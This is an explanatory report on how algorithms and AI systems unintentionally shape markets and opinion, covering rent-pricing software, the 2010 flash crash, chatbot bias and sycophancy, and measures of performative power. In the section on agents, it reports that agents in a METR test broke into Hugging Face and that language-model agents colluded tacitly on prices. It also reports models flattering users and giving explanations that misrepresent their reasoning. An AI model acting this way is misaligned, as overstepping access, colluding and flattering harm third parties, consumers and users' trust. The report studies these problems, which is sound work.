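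The effect on rents is disputed. In a separate suit against six property managers, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that the landlords' settlement with renters divides the money using estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500 a month, that would be $30 to $195. No court has found these estimates to be correct.

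The litigation has several parts, and in early November 2026 some of them were still open:

- A federal judge in North Carolina approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. Its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and the company may train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old. It also has to remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases, and accept a court-appointed monitor.
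- In the renters' class action in Tennessee, 41 landlords and property managers agreed to pay $359.9 million. They deny wrongdoing. The court gave its final approval on 15 October 2026. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the case as settled, but the court dismissed it only for the companies that had settled, and claims against RealPage and the others continue.
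- North Carolina's own case was still active in May. In Washington, DC, a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's lawsuit against RealPage and several landlords, according to Monterose (2026), in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

Renters filed the first class actions in late 2022 and took about four years to reach an approved settlement, even though there was a company to sue, a data feed to restrict and a list of features to remove. There would be none of these if two programs had learned to avoid price wars by observing public prices. The federal settlement doesn't rule out that kind of learning either, since its terms mostly concern confidential data and features that align prices.

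### The crash of 6 May 2010

Programs can also disrupt a market in minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when they suddenly fell another 5 to 6%, then recovered almost as fast. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs what happened.

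At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the passages that Mother Jones (2010) quotes from the report.

The program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. This is normally sensible, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers. But suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and the program therefore sells 1,800 in the next. If other traders then pass the same contracts back and forth, and volume rises to 60,000, the program will sell 5,400, even though there are no more real buyers than before.

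Other traders did pass contracts back and forth that afternoon. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, at first bought about 3,300 contracts. They then sold about 2,000 to reduce their holdings, which added to the pressure on the price. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's account of what followed, and other sources supply the times of the pause and recovery:

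| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:41–2:44 | Futures fall about 3%. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets buy futures and sell shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but increase their total holdings by only about 200. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software automatically pauses trading for five seconds. |
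| Next three minutes | The price rises from 1,056.75 to 1,097, or nearly 4%. |

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts. Many of the almost 8,000 individual shares and funds traded that day fell and recovered in a similar way, according to the executive summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (IFM, 2011). This gave buyers time to come back. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with starting the rally.

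Nobody seems to have wanted the crash. A seller loses money when its own orders push the price down, and Duffy (2010) told the Senate later that month that the exchange's review had so far found no evidence of improper or illegal trading. It is less certain how much the selling program contributed, since the market was already falling steeply that day. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, argues that the cause was one badly timed trade and not a problem with the system. But the size of the crash also depended on how other programs reacted to that trade. A price limit in the selling program, or a different reaction from the high-frequency firms, might have prevented much of the damage.

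Regulators and exchanges responded with more safeguards. Daly mentions a pilot scheme for circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, and a proposed audit trail that would combine order records. CME Group also called for an end to "stub quotes" (offers to trade valuable shares for as little as a penny) and for consistent rules on cancelling obviously mistaken trades.

Most of the losses disappeared quickly. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points within 15 minutes but ended the day down 347. Some people blamed the crash for part of the slowdown in trading over the following months, so it may have affected confidence for longer than it affected prices.

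### Agents that buy, sell and negotiate

Calvano and colleagues' programs started with no knowledge and could only choose a price. A language model has already learned a great deal from text, and a firm can instruct it in plain English, so it might not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn that price wars hurt profits. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studies this kind of pricing and cites research on how models' explanations can misrepresent how they reached a decision. An investigator therefore couldn't clear a pricing agent just by reading its stated reasons.

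Agents can also avoid competition by dividing a market, without agreeing on a price. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing collusion between language models, describes an earlier experiment in which language models ran simulated firms that sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. The firms remembered previous rounds but could not communicate directly. The paper reports that each firm still came to specialise. A firm that is the only major supplier of a product can charge more for it.

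*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines markets where sellers use different language models from one another. Calvano and colleagues had left open whether different types of programs would coordinate as easily, because they suspected that programs of the same type might find it easier.

Shopping agents bring a different risk. *Institutional AI* describes a 2026 paper by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit these agents' biases. Suppose the agents nearly always choose the first suitable listing. One seller charges £20 for a kettle. Another raises its price to £24 and pays the platform £3 per sale for the top position. It keeps £21, the platform earns £3, and the shopper pays £4 more than necessary. The seller and the platform don't need to agree on this arrangement, because each can discover separately that it earns them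 more.

Human shoppers have biases too, and platforms already sell the top positions in search results. An agent could do better than a person by comparing every listing, and if it does, sellers will have to cut their prices. Bias is most dangerous when many people use the same model, because it then affects all their purchases at once. The companies that build agents could remove a known bias fairly easily, for instance by shuffling the listings before the agent reads them, but they would have less reason to do so if the platforms paid them.

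It is hard to tell how much real trade such agents handle. McKinsey's survey counts companies that are scaling up agents for any purpose, not the purchases those agents make. The evidence on language-model agents as buyers and sellers therefore comes mainly from simulations, which can reveal a weakness but not how often it costs anyone money.

An agent can also affect things outside its market. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into a real company, Hugging Face, apparently to understand how the test was scoring them.

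### Visible crashes and invisible margins

The cases differ most in how easily people could notice the effect and reverse it.

| Case | Reach | Size | Persistence | Correctability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pricing programs | None outside the simulation | Large: 70–90% of the possible gain from collusion | High: prices recover within a few rounds of a forced cut | Uncertain: no agreement to find, but investigators could test the programs |
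| German petrol stations | Wide: many local markets in one country | Moderate for margins (9–28%), small for pump prices | Unknown | Low: hard to see, and no evidence of an agreement |
| RealPage | Wide, if the allegations are true | Disputed: estimates of 2–13% of rent | Possibly years: the settlement covers 2018–2025 | Moderate: courts changed the software, but slowly |
| Flash crash | Very wide: thousands of shares and funds | Large: a further fall of 5–6% | Low: mostly minutes | High: a five-second pause, then new safeguards |
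| Shopping agents | Unknown | Unknown outside simulations | Unknown | Probably high if developers notice and want to fix it |

The flash crash was easy to recognise because prices fell far below their level minutes earlier. Petrol prices change all the time with the cost of oil, so a driver has nothing to compare an extra 2 cents with. A circuit breaker wouldn't help, since it responds to sudden changes and the margin may rise slowly.

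Calvano and colleagues suggest a remedy that suits such cases better. Investigators could obtain a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated version of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. They would probably need the competitors' programs too. In the simulations, a program that had learned to collude with one competitor lost most of the gain from collusion when first paired with another, so testing it against an unfamiliar program could make it look competitive.

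## Does AI advice change what people believe and do?

A chatbot that summarises the news or recommends a supplier can only advise, and its effect on any one person is probably small. Many small effects can add up to a large one only if they point in the same direction.

### Small effects that add up or cancel out

Suppose 100 million people ask for advice on a choice between two options, and the advice has a 1% chance of changing each person's decision. About 1 million people will change their decision. If they all move towards the same option, the net shift is 1 million. If each moves in a random direction, independently of the others, most of the changes cancel out, and the net shift is typically about 1,000, the square root of 1 million.

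People who ask relatives, colleagues and shopkeepers get advice with many different biases, which partly cancel out. A single chatbot may have the same bias in millions of conversations, so even a weak bias matters. If 51% of a million people moved towards one option and 49% towards the other, the net shift would be 20,000 people, about twenty times what chance alone would typically produce.

| Direction of the 1 million changes | Typical net shift |
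|---|---|
| All towards the same option | 1,000,000 |
| 100 equally popular advisers, each moving its own users in one randomly chosen direction | 100,000 |
| 51% towards one option, 49% towards the other | 20,000 |
| Each in an independent random direction | 1,000 |

Having 100 advisers reduces the net shift only if they lean in different directions. If they all leaned the same way, the shift would be 1 million again.

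Human advice was never fully independent, because relatives and colleagues often read the same newspapers. The last row therefore understates how much people's decisions moved together before chatbots. Advice that leans the same way for everyone can also be useful. If one of two medicines is safer, it is better for everyone to hear that.

### Are different chatbots different advisers?

The companies that make popular chatbots train them on similar data with similar methods. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a benchmark question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that errors were most correlated among the largest and most accurate models, and were still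 correlated between models from different companies.

People would often agree on wrong answers too, because some wrong answers are tempting. The result also comes from benchmark questions, which have correct answers, and models that make the same factual errors may not agree on whether someone should leave her job. Still, it suggests that asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems.

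In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that sharing an adviser can make decisions worse even when the adviser is better than the ones it replaces. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with software that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

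A simpler example than theirs shows what can go wrong. Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. Each of the two recruiters independently has a 50% chance of ranking her first, and the software has a 70% chance. Any ranking that doesn't put her first puts her last.

| Who ranks the applicants | Chance that one of the firms hires her | Each firm's own chance |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter at each firm | 75% | 37.5% |
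| Software at one firm, a recruiter at the other | 85% | 52.5% with software, 32.5% with a recruiter |
| The same software at both firms | 70% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the software whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Both are then less likely to hire her than if they had kept their recruiters, because the shared ranking gives her one chance of being noticed instead of two. The supermarkets fell into the same kind of trap when they stopped checking orders. If the software found her 80% of the time, though, adopting it everywhere would be an improvement.

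Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the second candidate in the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. The trap can arise without a hidden flaw in the algorithm or anything unusual in the labour market.

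The loss may be modest, however. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. The paper doesn't settle whether this holds in other models of monoculture. Even when the average loss is small, a few people can be severely affected, such as an applicant whom every employer rejects because they all use the same software.

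### A slant nobody requested

A chatbot could have a large net effect on opinion only if it had a consistent slant and readers responded to it. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested for both with 1,912 Americans. Participants read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher. The AI summaries were factually accurate.

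Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after reading Wikipedia and 3.57 after reading GPT-4o's summaries. That difference would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. When the researchers told GPT-4o to take a liberal perspective, the average rose to 3.67, so the default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately slanted ones.

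The result is fragile. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each one. The study also covered only two events and one model, and participants gave their opinions immediately after reading. GPT-4o did tend to give a liberal framing to similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, even without the instruction to write as a historian.

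Wikipedia is only a reference point, since its own articles may be slanted. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, includes a comment that the effects could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. The experiment didn't follow anyone over time, so it doesn't show whether the effects build up or fade within a day.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked people to write about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences, and deliberately biased its suggestions towards one side. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, the two experiments had 2,582 participants, whose stated attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a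 shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that biased autocomplete suggestions could shift people's views even when they ignored the suggestions. Warning participants about the bias beforehand, or explaining it afterwards, didn't reduce the shift. This surprised the team because such warnings can protect people against misinformation, Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

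This experiment measures susceptibility. It can't show that ordinary writing assistants are biased or have changed anyone's politics, but it does suggest that a disclaimer might not protect users if a widely used assistant became biased by accident.

### Could chatbots make politics more moderate?

A lean shared by AI systems could also pull people towards the political centre. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that AI may counteract the polarising effects of social media. He credits John Burn-Murdoch, Dan Williams and Dylan Matthews with earlier versions of the idea. Social media feeds favour posts that get engagement, whereas a chatbot answers the question its user asks. AI companies also depend on business customers, such as lawyers and bankers, who need accurate answers. People who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed should therefore see better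 sources and less fringe political content.

If Kotran is right, moderation is an unintended influence, because the companies were trying to please lawyers and bankers. The potential audience is large. He cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 42% of US adults said they used chatbots to search for information.

Some evidence supports him. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries of news articles were less politically biased overall than the articles themselves. The summaries still kept a little of each outlet's slant, and sometimes added it to neutral articles. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% left-leaning ones. Of those from left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none right-leaning ones.

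Making individual articles more neutral can still tilt the news as a whole. On Israel and the Middle East, the summaries moved 45% of left-leaning articles towards neutral but only 33% of right-leaning ones. The typical summary was more neutral than the original, but someone who read only the summaries would have seen a more right-leaning mix of coverage than someone who read the articles.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's language model, is a counterexample. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its biographies of politicians with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's biography of Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, states neutrally that he signed an abortion ban in 2019, while Grokipedia's version of the sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Software that classifies political text put the probability that the sentence's author supported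 conservatives near 100% for Grokipedia and near zero for Wikipedia. The classifier seems oversensitive, since the phrase could be true. But earlier studies that the paper cites also found Grokipedia further to the right than Wikipedia and less neutral about politicians.

If xAI wanted that slant, it isn't an example of an unintended effect. Either way, whether an AI gives moderate answers depends on how a company builds and sells it, and a company that found a market for partisan answers could supply them. Kotran's argument also covers only people who replace their feed with a chatbot, since someone who uses both still sees the feed.

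### When approval is the target

Companies also want users to like their chatbots' answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

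This is a real case of the proxy failure Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, since a thumbs-up measures whether people like an answer, not whether it is good for them. It was easy to correct because users could see the flattery in their own conversations and one company could restore the old model for everyone, whereas the correction at Facebook took years.

Milder flattery is harder to notice and much more common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

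Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and half got a less flattering one. The flattered group rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The other two experiments used invented disputes and found larger effects. In one of them, telling people that a human had written the reply made no difference, so labelling advice as AI-generated probably wouldn't help much.

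People trusted the flattering chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains on ratings or measures return visits would have a reason to keep the flattery. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) suggested one way the flattery works. The flattering model's answers mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and took less account of that person's point of view.

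These experiments compare two kinds of chatbot, so they don't show whether asking a chatbot is worse than asking a friend or no one. They also measure what people said they would do, and someone who feels justified at first may still apologise later.

Flattery from a chatbot can affect many people in the same way without shifting average opinion. Suppose two flatmates quarrel over the washing-up, and each asks the same chatbot who is right. If it agrees with both of them, their opinions move in opposite directions and the average doesn't change, but both become less willing to apologise. A survey that measured only whether opinion had shifted towards one side would miss this effect, even if it had happened in a million homes.

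### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Sharma and colleagues looked for more serious effects in people's conversations with Claude over eight days in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They count a conversation as disempowering if it gives people false beliefs, or leads them to judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. Losing a skill alone doesn't count, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS isn't disempowered.

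Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values, so the study mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause effects such as false beliefs. Severe potential for false beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a delusion, was the most common kind of severe case, found in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

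The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. False beliefs usually arose because Claude agreed with something the user already believed, and Claude rarely made something up. In many of the conversations about personal decisions, users asked for a complete message to a partner or relative and seemed to send it unchanged.

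The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. People had adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions they seemed to regret in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

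Users gave lower ratings than average to conversations that contained signs of regret, but higher ratings than average to those in which they had adopted a false belief. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn about actions users regretted, such as sending a bad break-up message, but miss the false beliefs.

But the model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training was less of a problem than raw ratings would suggest. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and selected those the model scored highest. Disempowering answers were about as common among the selected answers as among all of them, so training on these scores would neither make the problem much worse nor fix it.

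In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Newer models may have been more agreeable, people may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The study covers only one company's product and uses another version of Claude to classify the conversations, although its classifications were usually close to those of human reviewers.

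Research by OpenAI and MIT, published in March 2025, found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so this doesn't establish that the chatbot harmed them. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and OpenAI didn't adopt the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm.

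### Officials who ask chatbots

AI advice to a few powerful people could matter more than advice to millions of others, but there is little evidence about it. Sharma and colleagues note that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use chatbots to help write speeches. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Records released to New Scientist that year showed that the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

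None of this shows that a chatbot changed a policy. To find out, researchers would need to compare what officials decided with what they would have decided without the chatbot, and governments rarely keep or publish the necessary records. Speeches are easier to study because they are public. If many politicians used the same few models, their phrases and arguments might become more alike, though copying one another could have the same effect.

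### Two weeks without a chatbot

Most people use chatbots for practical tasks, and even accurate, unbiased advice can affect their lives. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned about half to stop for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent on other devices.

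Over the two weeks, the group without AI became less lonely than the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also met more people in person and felt more supported. The difference in time spent socialising grew during the experiment. The researchers found no significant effect on mood, broader well-being or hours worked.

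As a side effect, using AI may lead people to turn to each other less. Productivity was the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and few of their conversations concerned relationships. But even asking a chatbot for a recipe can replace a phone call to a parent. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks said, without prompting, that they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 42% reported better social interactions, and a similar share noticed little or no change.

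The finding needs replication. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn a bonus of $80, compared with less than $6 for the others, and the extra money might have paid for a few evenings out. Before the final survey, 26% of the comparison group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar estimates. The study also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, so the finding may not apply to the people who depend on AI most.

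The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after everyone could use AI again, at 0.16 standard deviations, although only about 440 people answered that survey. Those who had gone without AI said they were using it less than the comparison group, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The difference in loneliness may have lasted because some of those who had gone without AI had got back into the habit of calling friends.

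People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from the break, while the time they spent on it each day made no difference. If the habit of asking other people fades over years, experiments that give chatbots to new users for a few weeks will miss much of the effect. This experiment could miss part of it too, because participants' friends still had chatbots. If a whole town gave up AI, people would also receive more calls from friends who needed help.

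### Who will write the next answers?

When a programmer posts a question on a public website, other people can read the replies for years, but if she asks a chatbot, usually nobody else sees the answer. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that visits and new questions at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, fell after ChatGPT's release. The fall was larger for topics that ChatGPT handled well. Reddit's communities for programmers showed no such decline, possibly because people also go there to socialize.

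Publishers face a similar problem when a search engine answers users' questions directly. The Pew Research Center studied Google searches by about 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not account for the whole difference, because Google may show them mostly for simple questions, which need fewer clicks anyway. But a publisher that loses readers has less money for reporting, including the reporting that future summaries would draw on.

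A shared stock of knowledge could shrink even if chatbots give each person good advice. For example, a hypothetical gardening site has 10,000 useful answers. Each year, 10% of them go out of date and users write 1,000 new ones, so the total stays the same. If chatbots take over most of the questions and users write only 400 new answers a year, the total will gradually fall to 4,000. It could fall further if the smaller site attracts fewer visitors, who write even less.

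Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) develop a more general version of this idea in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. When people make an effort to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to general knowledge. Accurate personal advice from AI makes this effort less worthwhile. If the advice is accurate enough, and people readily cut back on learning, general knowledge can eventually disappear. More accurate AI can then leave people worse off in the long run, even though it improves their decisions at first.

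Nobody in the model wants this, and no single person can prevent it, because each person's contribution to shared knowledge is tiny. But the result is theoretical, and a fall in questions on one website is weak evidence for it. Many of the lost questions may have been duplicates. AI could also add to general knowledge, for example by making discoveries or helping experts write down what they know. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always make people better off and a collapse less likely. A chatbot company could contribute by publishing useful new answers, with the user's permission, where other people can find and correct them.

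## How unintended influence can be measured

A company can test an assistant thoroughly before release and still not know how much it will change a society. Suppose a travel assistant recommends a quiet beach, and testers find the answer accurate. The assistant keeps giving the same answer after release, and on the first hot Saturday 20,000 people follow the recommendation, so the beach is no longer quiet. By the next summer, somebody has opened a car park and three bars there.

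An AI system's effect depends on how many people use it, what they use it for and how everyone else adapts. A company can only guess at these before release. People may ask a recipe assistant about their marriage, and the rest of society won't adapt to a system that only testers use. Testing can reveal a consistent slant or a tendency to flatter, but it can also miss such problems, as it did with flattery in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. To find out how much a system influences people, researchers have to study it in use.

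### How far an operator could move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a firm could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. An investigator first chooses a group of participants, U, and a set of changes the firm could make, F. For each participant u, z(u) is what they do now and zᶠ(u) is what they would do if the firm made change f. The investigator also chooses a way to measure the distance between two outcomes. Performative power is then

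P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σᵤ E[distance between z(u) and zᶠ(u)]

Here |U| is the number of participants, E is the average over random outcomes, and "sup" means, roughly, the largest value. The investigator works out how far each possible change would move participants on average, then takes the largest result.

For example, a website lists two plumbers, Ash and Birch, with Ash first. It could instead put Birch first, or place an advert above both. The table gives the chance that each of four customers calls Ash.

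| Customer | Ash first (now) | Birch first | Advert on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cara | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Dev | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Average distance from now | | 25 points | 12.5 points |

The website's performative power is 0.25, which comes from putting Birch first. Ana already knows Ash, so the order doesn't affect her. Dev distrusts whatever comes first, so he moves in the opposite direction from Ben and Cara. Distances are never negative, so his change adds to the total instead of cancelling part of theirs.

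An investigator who compared only the average chance of calling Ash would see it fall from 70% to 50%, or 20 points. This simpler comparison can understate performative power but never overstate it. The same is true of testing only one of the firm's possible changes, since another might have changed people's behavior more.

The measure suits unintended influence because the investigator doesn't need to know the firm's goals or whether the firm is achieving them. The participants can also be producers, such as the creators on a video platform. The platform's power over them is how much their videos would change if it changed its ranking.

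The same result can look small or large depending on how researchers report it. Hardt and colleagues apply their measure to an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advert in the first position got 0.0048 more clicks per view than it would have in the second. That is about one extra click per 200 views, but 21% of the usual click rate in the second position.

Performative power (P) also limits how much a forecaster can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that, compared with ordinary training on past data, steering can reduce the forecaster's average error by at most 4LP, where L is how sensitive the error is to changes in people's behaviour. If P is close to zero, the forecaster has almost no incentive to make people more predictable.

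In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model of competition, each firm's power can fall to zero when just two firms offer the same service. But measuring firms one at a time can miss their combined effect. If 100 firms each serve 1% of customers, no single firm can change average behaviour much. Hardt and colleagues show that these firms would have a monopoly's power if they colluded. They might have a similar effect without colluding if they all bought the same AI model.

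### Reordering Google's results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power for online search, using the EU's Google Shopping case as an example. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison services down its search results while showing its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission accused Google of favouring its own service, so the case isn't a clear example of unintended influence, but the method works whatever the company intended.

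The researchers built a browser extension called Powermeter, which didn't need Google's cooperation. Whenever a participant searched, it hid the page, chose an arrangement at random and showed the results, usually after about 40 milliseconds. It could swap two results or hide adverts and shopping boxes, but it never added anything. Piccardi and colleagues reordered X feeds in much the same way.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used the extension and made 56,971 clicks. The researchers left out searches where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results, and each person's first four days, when participants might have been more conscious of taking part. That left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

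Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points. The effect was largest on searches where Google normally shows a shopping box. On those searches, which accounted for 3.2% of the clicks, a result got 66% fewer clicks when it was one place lower on a page with adverts and boxes than when it was at the top of a page without them.

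Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so judging a search engine's ranking by clicks would usually make the ranking look right. Clicks also depended on the result itself, since Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show how to estimate the effect on a single website. Suppose 80% of its visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and the site would lose about 53% of those clicks if Google rearranged the results page. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's visitors.

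The researchers recruited people they trusted, contacting them personally or by email, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. However, the Commission had found a similar effect in the UK when a result moved down two places.

### What the measure leaves out

The experiment assumed that the way results were arranged in one search didn't affect how people behaved in the next. That is reasonable for a small change that nobody notices, but it means the experiment couldn't detect persistent effects, such as the possibility that someone who got worse results for a year might switch to another search engine. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

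Like the feed experiments, this one was too small to make producers adapt. If Google changed its ranking for everyone, shops might buy more adverts or copy whatever now ranked first. An investigator could treat the shops as the participants, but would have to wait for them to adapt and compare them with similar shops that the change hadn't affected.

Performative power can look low because a system has already had a large effect. The measure compares what people do now with what they would do after the firm's next change. On X, switching the ranking on shifted some political opinions, but switching it off didn't measurably shift them back. An investigator who tested only switching it off would have found little power over opinion and missed the earlier shift.

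A high score for performative power doesn't mean that anyone has been harmed. For example, a search engine that could hide every fraudulent shop would score highly. Hardt and colleagues therefore see performative power as a way to find cases that deserve further investigation.

### When participants affect one another

If vaccinating half a town ends an outbreak, the other half stays healthy too, so comparing the two halves would make the vaccine look useless. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one participant's result depends on what others receive. Most drug trials don't have this problem, because one patient's pill has no effect on another patient's blood pressure.

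Interference can also make an effect look larger than it is. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 similar jobs, and half of them use an AI assistant to write their applications. Those with the assistant get 60 of the jobs, and those without it get 40. In an experiment, the assistant would appear to raise a person's chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points. But if all 200 people used it, there would still be only 100 jobs, and everyone's chance would be 50%, the same as if nobody had used it.

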